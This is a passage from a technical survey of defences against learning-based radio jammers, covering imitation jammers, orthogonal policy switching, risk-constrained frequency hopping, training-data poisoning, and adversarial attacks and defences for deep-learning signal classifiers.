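Suppose channels 7 and 8 are good, and the network ranks them first and second, followed by 3 and 12. The transmitter chooses among these four channels with probabilities p = 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, in that order. The imitation predicts channel 7. If the real jammer is on channel 7, only channel 8 works, and the chance of success is 30 per cent. If the real jammer is on a bad channel, both 7 and 8 work, and the chance is 70 per cent. In the experiment, the imitation and the real jammer chose the same channel 82 per cent of the time on average. If that rate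 applies to this slot, the overall chance of success is 0.82 × 0.3 + 0.18 × 0.7, or about 37 per cent.

If the imitation had predicted channel 3, the transmitter would always have used channel 7. The real jammer would also have been on channel 3 in 82 per cent of those slots, so at least 82 per cent of the transmissions would have succeeded.

If a transmitter succeeds 37 per cent of the time when it predicts jamming and at most about 95 per cent of the time otherwise, it can average 90 per cent only if it predicts jamming in fewer than one slot in ten. The probabilities in this example are invented, but they suggest that avoiding predicted jamming is only a small part of the defence. Most of the benefit seems to come from disrupting the jammer's training. Whenever the jammer gets good at predicting, the transmitter's choices become random, which leaves the jammer little to learn from. Once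 the jammer's predictions fail, the transmitter follows its own network almost all the time. The experiment fits this account, since accuracy rose to 90 per cent only gradually after the defence began.

Wang and colleagues reject a simpler design, in which the transmitter always moves to its second-choice channel when it expects to be jammed, because the jammer could learn that move.

This defence assumes more about the jammer than the others do. It assumes that the jammer is an actor-critic agent that tries to land on the transmitter's channel. Under that assumption, the defence is robust to changes in the imitation jammer. Changing the imitation's reward altered the final accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, and changing the size of its network made no difference. The tests did not vary the real jammer, so they do not show what happens when it uses another algorithm or has another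 goal.

### Switching between orthogonal policies

The third defence switches between two policies instead of adding randomness. The policies find good channels in different orders, and when the jammer has learned one, the transmitter changes to the other. The more the two orders differ, the less the jammer's knowledge carries over.

To measure the difference, Wang and colleagues count successful moves. For a policy π and a gap of τ slots, the transition matrix M has one row and one column per channel. The entry in row a and column b is the number of times the policy succeeded on channel a and then, τ slots later, on channel b. The correlation of two policies is

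R = (sum of the products of matching entries in the two matrices) ÷ (total of the first matrix × total of the second)

and two policies are orthogonal if R is close to zero.

In an example with four channels, policy A repeats the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and policy B repeats the order 1, 4, 3, 2. Each makes 100 successful moves, 25 of each kind. For a gap of one slot, the two policies share no moves, so R = 0. Comparing policy A with itself gives R = 4 × 25 × 25 ÷ (100 × 100) = 0.25, the highest value possible here. A third policy that repeats the order 1, 2, 4, 3 shares only the move from 1 to 2 with policy A, so R = 0.0625.

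Matrices for a single gap are not enough, however. Over two slots, policies A and B both go from channel 1 to 3, 3 to 1, 2 to 4 and 4 to 2, so a jammer that predicted from the channel used two slots ago could follow both without relearning. Wang and colleagues therefore use matrices for several gaps at once.

They start with two copies of the trained transmitter and push them apart in turns. While policy 1 trains, it explores in 90 per cent of slots, and it favours moves that policy 2 seldom makes. For each gap τ, it looks up the channel a that it used τ slots ago and gives every possible next channel b a weight of

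1 ÷ (policy 2's count of moves from a to b + 1)

If policy 2 has moved from channel 1 to channel 4 in 99 cases and never from 1 to anywhere else, channel 4 gets a weight of 0.01 and the other 15 channels get 1 each. After scaling the weights to add up to 1, the program combines them over all gaps:

exploration probabilities ∝ Σ_τ ϱ^(τ−1) × η(τ) × (scaled weights for gap τ − 1/N) + 1/N + β × (policy 2's successful use of each channel)

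N is the number of channels, and ϱ, which is below 1, gives older choices less weight. The factor η(τ) is +1.5 if the choice τ slots ago succeeded and −0.5 if it failed. Policy 1 still learns only from rewards, so it keeps the unusual moves that lead to good channels and drops the rest. Then the policies swap roles.

The last term encourages the two policies to share channels. Without it, two policies that used entirely separate channels would have a correlation of zero, but the jammer could tell from the current channel which policy was in use and so learn both at once. In the four-channel example, a jammer that sees only channel 1 can't tell whether channel 2 or channel 4 comes next.

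A jammer that also remembers the previous slot can tell which policy the transmitter is using. For example, if the transmitter has just moved from channel 4 to channel 1, it must be using policy A. The observer with memory defeated the ensembles of Zhan and colleagues in the same way. The defence therefore depends on how slowly the jammer relearns. In the experiment, the transmitter checks its accuracy every 2,000 slots and changes policy if accuracy has fallen below a threshold such as 40 per cent.

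After training, policy 1 mostly moved between adjacent channels and policy 2 mostly skipped them. With no jammer, their accuracies were 80.5 and 71.5 per cent, compared with about 95 per cent for the original policy. Wang and colleagues advise using the original policy when there is no attack. Under attack, average accuracy was about 52 per cent and stayed near that level over time. The jammer adapted more easily to policy 1, which was closer to the transmitter's original behaviour.

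The designers say this defence makes no assumptions about the attacker or the environment. It needs no model of the jammer, but the two policies must exist before the attack, and both must suit the current pattern of good channels.

### Telling jamming from a changed environment

That dependence on the current pattern is useful. A sudden fall in accuracy may mean that a jammer has arrived or that the pattern of good channels has changed. The transmitter should respond to a jammer with a defence and to a changed pattern with retraining, which takes a long time.

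For comparison with jamming, Wang and colleagues shuffled the order in which the good channels rotate, with no jammer present. With the imitation defence, accuracy dropped and then climbed towards 90 per cent, much as it does under jamming, so this defence doesn't distinguish a new channel order from a jammer. Recovery was also slower and less steady than for an undefended transmitter, because the imitation kept interfering.

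With the orthogonal policies, accuracy clearly distinguished jamming from the shuffle. Under jamming, it fluctuated around 55 per cent and stayed above 20 per cent, but after the shuffle it immediately fell almost to zero. A jammer blocks one channel at a time and has to relearn after every switch, whereas a new rotation makes both policies wrong at the same time.

The test works as follows:

1. When accuracy falls sharply, start switching between the orthogonal policies.
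2. If accuracy recovers and fluctuates, conclude that a jammer is present and change to the imitation defence.
3. If accuracy does not recover, conclude that the environment has changed and retrain without any defence.

In a trial with a jammer, the attack began at slot 2,000 and the transmitter switched to the imitation defence at slot 10,000. It operated at roughly half accuracy for about 8,000 slots while it identified the cause.

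The tests changed the environment only by reshuffling all the channels, which is the easiest kind of change to recognise. If only a few channels had changed places, the orthogonal policies would still have succeeded sometimes, and the transmitter might have misclassified the change as jamming. The rule also doesn't cover the case where a jammer arrives while the environment is changing.

### Saved policies for channel and power control

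Training orthogonal policies in advance is harder when the transmitter must choose its power as well as its channel. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control* (Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar, 2021) simulates two transmitter-receiver pairs that share four channels of varying quality. Each transmitter either stays silent or chooses a channel and one of five power levels, giving 21 possible actions. The goal is to maximise the sum rate, which is the sum of log₂(1 + SINR) over the two pairs. SINR is the power of the wanted signal divided by the combined power of interference and noise.

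The jammer is a deep Q-network that blocks two of the four channels in each slot, with the same maximum power as a transmitter. It sometimes pauses to listen for the busiest channels, but never twice in a row. It trained for 20,000 slots, less than 5 per cent of the transmitters' training time, and by then had cut the sum rate from about 8.4 to below 1.5.

Retraining the transmitters under attack worked for a while and then failed badly. With two channels jammed and two transmitters that could interfere with each other, the network often got a good reward when one of them stayed silent. It chose silence more and more often, until the transmitters hardly sent anything. This collapse came after about 500,000 slots of retraining in one run and 1.45 million in another.

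Wang and colleagues took new policies from the failed retraining. The network had passed through many ways of coping with the jammer before it collapsed, and the central unit that trained it had saved 72 versions at regular intervals. They computed transition matrices for these versions, this time also recording the reward level at each move. They then picked the eight versions least correlated with the others, leaving out the last few because these came from the collapse. Each transmitter loads the eight policies in rotation and retrains each a little while using it. A full rotation takes 720,000 slots, or 90,000 per policy, which is too short for a policy to collapse.

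The average sum rate rose above 5, about 60 per cent of its level before the attack. This was higher than the rate undefended transmitters had achieved against a jammer that picked channels at random, which suggests that the learning jammer's predictions had become useless. The attack had started at slot 50,000, but the rate jumped only at about slot 2.4 million, after the second rotation had begun. If a slot lasted a millisecond, the transmitters would have waited almost 40 minutes for the improvement.

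Like the orthogonal policies, this defence does not model the jammer, and its designers suggest that it could work against many kinds of attack. But the saved policies all come from retraining against one jammer, and the simulations include no other learning jammer. The defence also assumes that the transmitters notice the attack and can take more than a million slots to collect policies.

### A limit on the risk in each slot

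Later work has put more of the randomness into the learning method itself. *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication* (2026) describes an agent with 16 channels that receives a small bonus for spreading its choices:

bonus = 0.02 × H, with H = −Σ p(i) × log p(i)

H is the entropy of the agent's probabilities. With natural logarithms, it is 0 when the agent always uses one channel and about 2.77 when it uses all 16 equally, so the bonus is at most 0.055. The bonus is mainly meant to stop the agent from settling on one or two channels and failing to notice when the jammer moves. It encourages variety but guarantees no limit on how often the jammer will succeed.

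In game theory, a transmitter that plays an equilibrium strategy guarantees itself a minimum return even if the jammer adapts (*Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning*, 2025). Earlier methods for learning such a strategy assumed that the transmitter could see the jammer's action at the start of each hop, which is rarely practical.

Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Model-Adaptive and Risk-Constrained Frequency Hopping Against Predictive Jammers*, instead limit the chance of a hit in every slot. Let h(k) be the probability that the jammer attacks channel k, and p(k) the probability that the transmitter uses it. The transmitter must satisfy

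Σ p(k) × h(k) ≤ τ

where τ is the permitted risk. If its preferred probabilities p₀ break the limit, it moves to the closest set that satisfies it:

p(k) ∝ p₀(k) × exp(−λ × h(k))

with λ just large enough to bring the risk down to τ. Suppose there are four channels, and the transmitter wants to use the first with probability 0.7 and the others with probability 0.1 each. The jammer attacks one channel, with the same probabilities. The risk is 0.7 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.52. To bring it down to 0.3, the transmitter lowers the first channel's probability to one third and raises each of the others to two ninths. Picking evenly among the four would give a risk of 0.25, but would ignore what the transmitter knows about channel quality.

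Balcan and colleagues apply the same limit to every action. Chen and Zhou restrict only the channels that the jammer is likely to attack, so a transmitter can use a good channel freely when the jammer is unlikely to attack it. If every channel's risk exceeds the limit τ, the transmitter uses the safest channels available.

Chen and Zhou's best-known figures are for another part of the method, which chooses between one model of the channels for all conditions and separate models for different conditions. This part kept 95.5 per cent of the benefit of separate models when they helped, and avoided 77.7 per cent of the harm when they did not.

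The risk guarantee is exact provided that the jammer commits to its channels before the transmitter sets its probabilities, and that the transmitter knows h. In the simulations, the transmitter knows h because both sides see the same public forecast of the jammer's preferences. A real jammer has no reason to reveal h, so the transmitter would have to estimate it, perhaps with an imitation jammer, and an error in the estimate could push the true risk above the limit.

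## Misleading the jammer's training and adapting to its changes

A transmitter can choose channels at random, which leaves a jammer little to learn. It can also give the jammer wrong examples to learn from, or work out the jammer's behaviour before that behaviour changes.

### Deliberate wrong decisions

Erpek and colleagues tried giving wrong training examples to their single-channel jammer. The jammer trains its classifier on 500 records. Each record pairs the signal power sensed in the 10 most recent slots with a label, "ACK" or "no ACK", that shows whether an acknowledgement followed. Without the defence, the jammer cut throughput from 0.766 to 0.050 packets per slot and missed 4.18 per cent of the transmissions that would have succeeded.

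The jammer never sees the transmitter's own measurements, but the transmitter largely controls the jammer's labels. If the transmitter stays silent on a free channel, the jammer records "no ACK" next to measurements that normally come before an acknowledgement. Sending on a busy channel can produce the opposite error, but most of these transmissions fail.

The transmitter chooses its deliberate mistakes using its own classifier, which scores each slot between 0 and 1. A score below 0.25 means that the channel is idle, and a higher score means that it is busy. The transmitter reverses its decisions in slots with scores close to 0 or 1. For example, a slot that scores 0.02 is plainly idle, and the jammer can probably recognise this too, so a false label there contradicts a clear pattern. If the score were 0.24, a false label would have little effect on what the jammer learns, because the slot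 is ambiguous anyway.

Each reversed decision on an idle channel costs a transmission. Without a jammer, about 77 transmissions succeed in every 100 slots. If the transmitter reverses a tenth of its decisions, it gives up roughly a tenth of these successes and keeps 69. But a jammer trained on the spoiled labels misses 17.5 per cent of the 69, so about 12 get through, compared with about 3 before. The table repeats this estimate for other levels and compares it with the measured results, all per 100 slots:

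| Decisions reversed | Successes if nobody jammed | Share the jammer misses | Estimated successes | Measured successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77 | 4.2% | 3 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 69 | 17.5% | 12 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 61 | 32.8% | 20 | 21.6 |
| 30% | 54 | 33.9% | 18 | 19.4 |
| 50% | 38 | 39.0% | 15 | 17.0 |

The measured figures are slightly higher, probably because some transmissions survive jamming. Raising the level from 20 to 30 per cent loses about eight more transmissions and increases the jammer's miss rate by only one point, so throughput falls. The best level gives 0.216 packets per slot, which is more than four times the undefended figure but only 28 per cent of the throughput without a jammer.

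Deliberately making wrong decisions doesn't help against a jammer that doesn't learn. When the transmitter reversed 20 per cent of its decisions, throughput fell from 0.383 to 0.306 under random jamming, and from 0.140 to 0.120 under a jammer that reacted to the current signal level. Since the type of jammer may be unknown, Erpek and colleagues made the transmitter search for the best share of decisions to reverse. It tries one share for 500 slots, measures its throughput, and moves towards whichever share works best. After about ten trials, it settled on 20 per cent against the learning jammer and zero against the other two.

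A jammer with more than one method could counter this defence by going back to reacting to the signal level when it noticed that its classifier had become unreliable. That method holds throughput to 0.140 even when the transmitter makes no deliberate mistakes. The defence therefore helps much less against a flexible jammer than the figure of 0.216 suggests.

The defence also depends on timing, because false labels only spoil a classifier that trains while the transmitter is making mistakes. A jammer can gather its examples quickly. Erpek and colleagues gave theirs a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce synthetic data that a second network cannot distinguish from real data. It made 500 synthetic records from 10 real ones, and the jammer's miss rate fell from 21.4 to 10.7 per cent, about the same as with 500 real records. Preparing the data took 33 seconds instead of 500.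 The transmitter would have to start making mistakes before it had any sign of a jammer to spoil such a short training period, and reversing 20 per cent of its decisions reduces its throughput by about a fifth when nobody is jamming.

### The defence against spectrum poisoning

*Spectrum Data Poisoning with Adversarial Deep Learning* (2019), which introduced the spectrum poisoning attack, ended with a call for new defences. In their longer study of the attack, Sagduyu and colleagues used deliberate mistakes as a defence. Their adversary, which jams the sensing phase, also trains on acknowledgements. Reversing decisions raised throughput from 3.13 to 76.04 per cent of the ideal, but this required reversals in 60 per cent of the eligible slots, a much larger share than in the previous case. At 80 per cent, throughput fell to 56.25 per cent of the ideal.

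The recovery is less impressive given how many transmissions it required. In 500 slots, of which 96 were free, the transmitter originally sent 98 times and delivered 95 packets. With the defence, it delivered 73 packets in about 404 transmissions, judging by its reported success ratio of 18.07 per cent. A transmitter that ignored its sensor and sent in every slot would succeed in about 19 per cent of its transmissions and use nearly all the free slots, because this adversary does not jam the data phase. The defence did make the adversary's predictions much worse, raising its larger error rate from 4.21 to 69.44 per cent. Even so, much of the gain may come from sending when the sensor reports a busy channel.

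The extra transmissions would interfere with other users. Sagduyu and colleagues propose a version in which the receiver deceives the adversary instead. The transmitter adds one bit that marks a slot as a defence slot. If the channel is free, the transmitter sends its data as usual and the receiver withholds the acknowledgement. If the channel is busy, the transmitter sends only the marker bit, and the receiver acknowledges it. The adversary collects the same false labels, but the transmitter no longer has to waste free slots. Sagduyu and colleagues expect this version to perform at least as well as the original defence, but they report no separate measurements.

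*IoT Network Security from the Perspective of Adversarial Deep Learning* (2019) treats the choice of how many mistakes to make as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. The transmitter first sets its rate of mistakes, and the adversary then trains the best classifier it can. Against an attack that exploits the order of priority among devices, the defence raised throughput from 11.92 to 32.31 per cent.

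### Staying below the jammer's threshold

A transmitter can learn its own model instead of spoiling the jammer's. Many studies of such transmitters simulate a jammer that behaves the same way whatever the transmitter does. Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2025) write in *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* that policies trained this way fail when a sophisticated jammer adapts. Their jammer listens in each slot and transmits if the power it receives exceeds a threshold. On a scale where the transmitter's maximum power is 1, the threshold is 0.4 if the jammer transmitted in the previous slot and 0.2 if it did not. A high-power transmission therefore affects how the jammer behaves in the next slot.

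The transmitter observes only whether the jammer attacked in the previous slot. It learns a Q-value for each of 101 power levels, using the data rate, log₂(1 + SINR), as the reward.

The baseline transmitter always uses full power, so the jammer always detects and jams it, and its rate averages about 0.02 bits per second per hertz. The learning agent averaged about 1.83 by keeping its power just low enough to avoid detection. The researchers moved the jammer three times during training. When they moved it closer to the transmitter, the jamming rate jumped, then dropped again within a few episodes as the agent lowered its power.

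The 85-fold gain is due more to a weak baseline than to the agent. If the jammer's detector is free of noise, a transmitter with a constant power of 0.19 never triggers it and gets a rate of log₂(1 + 0.19/0.1) = 1.54, which is 84 per cent of the agent's average. The agent's advantages over such a transmitter are that it doesn't need to be told the threshold and can use more power when the jammer is farther away. Full power with no jammer would give a rate of 3.46, so the jammer takes away nearly half the capacity while hardly transmitting, because the agent has to limit its power to avoid detection.

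With two channels, the jammer stays on a channel after a hit with a probability of 0.8 and moves after a miss with the same probability. An agent that chose its channel, power and modulation earned about twice the total reward of a transmitter that changed channels periodically and kept its other settings fixed. Sagduyu and colleagues offer no guarantee for either agent, and both face a jammer with fixed rules.

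The jammer in *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication* learns in a simple way. It counts how often the drone moves from each channel to every other and blocks the most likely next channel. The drone agent ended up using all 16 channels almost equally and avoided the jammer in 96 to 97 per cent of slots. Against a jammer that blocks one channel at a time, picking uniformly at random would succeed in 15 out of 16 slots, or 93.75 per cent, so adaptation improved on random hopping by only about three percentage points. Random hopping also sacrifices no channel quality here because, unlike in the simulation of Wang and colleagues, all channels are equally good on average.

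### Two learning agents

*Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Access in Cognitive IoT Networks* (Abdolkhani and Hamouda, 2025) models the jammer as a full reinforcement learning agent. The jammer observes the state of the whole network, picks one of five channels to jam, and receives the negative of the transmitter's data rate as its reward. The same group's earlier paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for EH-Enabled Cognitive-IoT Under Jamming Attacks* (Abdolkhani, Abdel Khalek and Hamouda, 2025), used a jammer that attacked at random times and did not learn.

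The transmitter is a small battery-powered device that shares channels with licensed users and charges itself from radio signals. In each slot it makes up to three decisions in order:

1. A network decides whether to transmit or to harvest energy.
2. If the device transmits, another network picks the channel.
3. An actor-critic agent sets the power, as a continuous number between 0.01 and 0.1 watts.

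The baselines are a version that chooses from fixed power levels and two "flat" agents that make all three decisions at once. The hierarchical agent had the highest data rate and energy efficiency of the four, and came close to an ideal agent with perfect knowledge of its surroundings. About 2.5 per cent of its transmissions were on the jammed channel.

The higher data rate seems to come from better management of power and energy. Avoiding the jammer doesn't explain it, since one of the flat agents met the jammer even less often and still delivered less data. The low collision rate also needs careful interpretation, because the transmitter's listed inputs include an indicator of the jammer's current activity. A device that can sense an attack before it transmits has an easier task than Wang and colleagues' transmitter, which learned about a channel only by using it. Abdolkhani and Hamouda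 don't prove a bound on the harm that their jammer, or a better one, could do.

### Modelling the jammer's rule

Deep reinforcement learning needs a lot of experience, so a jammer may change its behaviour before the transmitter has learned it. *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (Liu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the experience needed by using what a radar can observe about the jammer. Each pulse of the simulated radar has four parts, and each part can use any of three frequencies, which gives 3⁴ = 81 possible pulses. The jammer stores recent pulses and chooses its own frequencies by a fixed rule.

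The radar keeps a probability for every possible pulse and updates them after each round by much the same rule as Balcan and colleagues:

new probability of a ∝ old probability of a × exp(−η × cost of a)

The cost runs from 0 for a clear echo to 1 for a useless one, and η sets the learning speed. Suppose two pulses each have a probability of 0.5, with costs of 0.8 and 0.2, and η is 1. After one update, their probabilities are 0.35 and 0.65.

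A radar normally learns only how well the pulse it sent performed. Exp3, a standard algorithm used as one baseline, has to estimate from this single result how the other pulses would have performed, so it learns slowly. Liu and colleagues' radar also reads the jammer's frequencies from the returning signal, so it can calculate how each of the 81 pulses would have performed against that jamming and update them all correctly after one round.

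Their stronger algorithm also predicts the jammer. For each pair of recent rounds, it counts what the jammer did next and keeps a separate set of probabilities. In one test, the jammer looked at the last two pulses and jammed their most common frequency with probability 0.7 or the second most common with probability 0.3. A radar that has learned this rule can send its next pulse entirely on the remaining frequency.

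The table shows roughly how many pulses each algorithm needed to reach a consistently good signal, meaning a SINR of 3 decibels. The radar sends 1,000 pulses per second.

| Jammer | Deep Q-network | Opponent model |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses the same probabilities | 40,000 | 8 |
| Copies parts of the last two pulses | 200,000 | 1,200 |
| Jams the two most common frequencies | 1,200,000 | 2,200 |

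Against the last jammer, the opponent model needed about two seconds and the deep Q-network needed 20 minutes. Exp3 reached the target only against the unchanging jammer, after about 9,000 pulses.

Liu and colleagues also prove bounds on regret, which is the radar's total cost minus the cost of some better strategy chosen with hindsight. For the algorithm that updates all 81 pulses but does not predict the jammer,

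regret against the best fixed strategy ≤ 2√[(1 + σ²) × N × ln(81)]

where N is the number of pulses and σ measures the error in the radar's power estimates. With N = 10,000 and a negligible σ, the regret is at most 419, or about 0.04 per pulse. This bound does not depend on the jammer's strategy, but like the guarantee of Balcan and colleagues, it is of little use if every fixed strategy does badly.

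The opponent model has a more demanding benchmark, the best choice for each individual pulse. Its bound has the same form, except that N is multiplied by the number of possible histories. If a history contains the last two pulses of both radar and jammer, there are at least 81⁴ possible histories, or about 43 million. The bound is then not useful until N reaches about 757 million, which would take almost nine days. The radar learned far faster in simulation, probably because few of the possible histories occurred.

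This guarantee also requires the jammer's rule to stay the same. Liu and colleagues estimate the rule from the radar's entire record, so old observations count as much as new ones. If the jammer has responded to a certain history in one way 100 times and then changes its response, that history must occur another 100 times before the estimated probability of the new response reaches one half. A jammer could exploit this by following one rule until the radar relies on it, then switching.

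### How learning exposes the transmitter

The same risk applies to any transmitter that keeps learning from signals the jammer can influence. Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek show how an adversary could time such an attack. The adversary monitors how well its own classifier predicts acknowledgements. A sudden change in accuracy suggests that the transmitter has just retrained, and after several changes the adversary can work out the retraining schedule. It then tries attacks of different lengths before the next update. When making the attack longer does no extra harm, the attack already covers the whole period in which the transmitter collects data.

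After training on poisoned data, the transmitter sent in 158 of 500 slots instead of 98, and its success ratio fell from 96.94 to 60.76 per cent, even though the adversary had stopped transmitting. Freezing the transmitter's model would prevent this poisoning, but would also give a learning jammer the fixed target it needs. Retraining at irregular times would be a compromise that at least makes the schedule harder to infer.

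*A Game-Theoretic Learning Framework for Multi-Agent Intelligent Wireless Networks* (2018) warns that if several transmitters each run their own Q-learning and treat the others as part of the environment, the network may never settle into an equilibrium. A jammer could benefit from that instability without learning anything.

### Tests on real radios

All the performance figures above come from simulations, in which the designer decides what the jammer can hear and how it learns. Hardware tests are rarer. The 2018 framework paper describes an anti-jamming case study built around a testbed. *Cooperative Mitigation against Learning-Based Reactive Jammers* (Hazra and Harshan, 2026) reports tests of a form of deception on software-defined radios, which do most of their signal processing in software.

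Their jammer blocks the victim's frequency band while listening to the other bands. If the energy on any of them changes, it suspects the victim has moved and redirects its power. The victim moves to the band of a cooperating device called the helper. The two then divide their power between the old band and the new one so that the energy on both looks almost the same as before, and the jammer stays where it is.

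Hazra and Harshan recorded real energy measurements with and without this countermeasure and used them to train several kinds of classifier, including a convolutional network. None could detect the countermeasure with high probability, even when its training data included examples of it. This is better evidence than a simulated detector would provide. The method needs a suitable helper and a shared secret key, however, and the experiment tested whether a jammer can notice a fixed countermeasure, which is easier to arrange than a test in which both sides keep learning over the air.

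Equipment for such a contest is still under development. *StormWave* (2026) presents an open-source, portable platform for testing how well ground and aerial radio links withstand interference, and lists adaptive, learning-driven interference as future work.

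## Do image and agent defences protect a radio?

Adversarial training, input checks and certificates come mostly from work on images and games. One view is that they also apply to radio, because a radio that uses a neural network has the same weakness as any other network. The opposing view is that a jammer transmits power into a shared channel rather than making a small change to an input, so a network that ignores small changes does not help a receiver that cannot decode the message.

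### From a pixel budget to a power budget

An image attacker can set each pixel separately. A radio attacker usually has to transmit, and the signal changes on its way to the receiver. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, describe what arrives as

received signal = H₁ × x + H₂ × δ + noise

Here x is the wanted signal and δ is the attacker's perturbation. H₁ and H₂ are the channels from the transmitter and the attacker to the receiver, and they weaken each sample and shift its phase. The attacker's power limit means the sum of the squares of δ cannot exceed P. This limit applies at the attacker's antenna, but the classifier's output depends on H₂ × δ, the perturbation that reaches the receiver.

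Suppose an attacker can cause an error by raising the first of two received samples and lowering the second. The channel multiplies the first sample by 0.6 and the second by −0.3, where the minus sign stands for a half-turn in phase. With a total power of 1, the attacker could try three plans:

| Plan | Samples sent | Samples received | Total push towards an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the channel | 0.71, −0.71 | 0.42, 0.21 | 0.21 |
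| Cancel out the channel | 0.45, 0.89 | 0.27, −0.27 | 0.54 |
| Put more power where the channel is strong | 0.89, 0.45 | 0.54, −0.13 | 0.67 |

An attacker who ignores the channel pushes the second sample in the wrong direction. Cancelling the channel's effect corrects this but uses most of the power on the weaker sample.

Kim and colleagues found the same order in simulation. They attacked a convolutional classifier of the kind O'Shea and colleagues designed, using RML2016.10a, a benchmark of 220,000 simulated signals in 11 modulations. At low power, Sadeghi and Larsson's earlier attack, which does not account for the channel, did almost no harm when the perturbation passed through a realistic channel. The attack that favours strong parts of the channel did the most damage at most power levels. An attack designed for one receiver had no effect on a second receiver with a different channel,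 but a single perturbation designed for both receivers could fool them.

The channel therefore gives a radio some protection that an image classifier lacks, but how much depends on what the attacker knows about the channel and how far away the attacker is. In the same simulations, attackers who knew only the channel's statistics did less harm than those who knew the channel exactly. If received power falls with distance to the power 2.7, a common assumption for cities, an attacker who halves the distance delivers about 6.5 times as much power from the same transmitter.

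Researchers usually state the radio budget as a perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR), the power of the perturbation divided by the power of the noise at the receiver. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, convert it into an l2 budget:

ε = (l2 size of the received signal) × √[PNR / (SNR + 1)]

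SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, and the 1 appears because the received signal already includes noise. Both ratios are often given in decibels, where 10 dB means a factor of 10 and −10 dB means a factor of one tenth. With an SNR of 10 dB and a PNR of −10 dB, ε is √(0.1/11), or 9.5 per cent of the signal's size. The perturbation then has under 1 per cent of the received power and a tenth of the noise's power.

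Once a perturbation reaches the network's input, radio models fail much as image models do. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded signals from ten commercial transmitters and trained networks to recognise each device by its small hardware flaws. The fast gradient sign method made a convolutional network misidentify 87.2 per cent of packets, and PGD 96.2 per cent. A single universal perturbation, built with other devices and another network, succeeded 81.7 per cent of the time. The researchers added the perturbations to the recorded signals digitally, so the results reflect the networks' weakness more than the danger from a distant transmitter.

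### Defences for modulation classifiers

Kim and colleagues based their defence on randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times and takes a vote among the network's predictions. They first added ten noisy copies of every signal to the training set. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 or 0.005 raised accuracy at every PNR they tested, apparently because the network had more parameters than training signals and benefited from extra data. More noise than that lowered accuracy. Radio signals are already noisy, unlike photographs, so a little added noise does less harm.

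At test time, the classifier labels 20 noisy copies of a signal and chooses the most common label, but abstains if the vote is too close. In one example, an attacker had disguised a signal with 64-QAM modulation as 16-QAM. The classifier labelled 14 copies as 64-QAM and six as 16-QAM. A split at least that uneven would occur 11.5 per cent of the time if both classes were equally likely, so the classifier abstained. In another example, it labelled all 20 copies correctly and answered with 95 per cent confidence.

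These two cases show how the vote works but not how often it succeeds. The guarantee is also small. By the formula of Cohen and colleagues, 20 matching votes with a noise standard deviation of 0.001 certify an l2 radius of only about 0.001. That radius applies to the perturbation as received, so an operator must also know the attacker's channel to work out how much transmit power it covers.

*Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) improved on plain smoothing by adding a low-pass filter. In RML2016.10a, most of a clean signal's energy lies at low frequencies, whereas the perturbations from common attacks spread across the whole range, so the filter removes a larger share of the attack than of the signal. For BPSK, a simple modulation, the filter kept 67 per cent of the signal's power and 41 per cent of the perturbation's. Filtering and smoothing together raised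 accuracy by an average of 19.37 per cent under the fast gradient sign method and 18.21 per cent under PGD.

The filter does not suit every signal. For single-sideband AM, it kept only about 10 per cent of the signal but half of the perturbation. An attacker who knows about the filter could also put all the perturbation's power at low frequencies. A certificate makes no assumption about frequency, so it would still hold against that attacker, but only within its radius. With a noise standard deviation of 0.001 and the 10,000 noisy copies that Zhang and colleagues used, no radius can exceed about 0.0032. The smallest attack budget in their comparison of defences was 0.005, so no proof guarantees the accuracy gains they measured under attack.

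Other defences reject suspicious signals. In *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024) combined rejection with noise injection and label smoothing, which trains a network to give less extreme confidence scores. They reported detecting adversarial signals with high accuracy. In *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025), the same researchers found that rejection also gave significantly higher accuracy than an undefended network under white-box universal perturbations. *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* (2024) describes a defence that combines rejection, label smoothing and adversarial training, and that did better than the earlier rejection scheme on real radio signals.

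Refusing to classify a strange signal suits some radios better than others. A spectrum monitor can flag the signal and wait for the next one, but a receiver that needs the classification to decode a message loses the message when the classifier refuses, and blocking the message may have been the attacker's only goal.

### Robustness on a small device

Many radios run on batteries and cannot carry a large network, and adversarial training works worse on small ones. The distillation study measured this with transformers on RML2016.10a, at an SNR of 10 dB and under white-box PGD:

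| Adversarially trained network | Parameters | PNR −30 dB | PNR −20 dB | PNR −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 801,675 | 86.3% | 82.2% | 63.1% |
| Compact | 230,699 | 78.8% | 74.5% | 50.8% |

Zhang and colleagues closed most of this gap by having the compact network imitate the large one. A transformer's attention map sets how much each patch of the signal draws on every other. The compact network learns to classify attacked signals while keeping its attention maps close to those of the large network:

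training loss = L(compact network's output on x′, y) + Σ (distance between the two networks' attention maps on x′)

Here x′ is a signal altered by three steps of PGD, and y is its correct label. The large network has four layers and the compact one has two, so each compact layer learns from three of the large network's layers.

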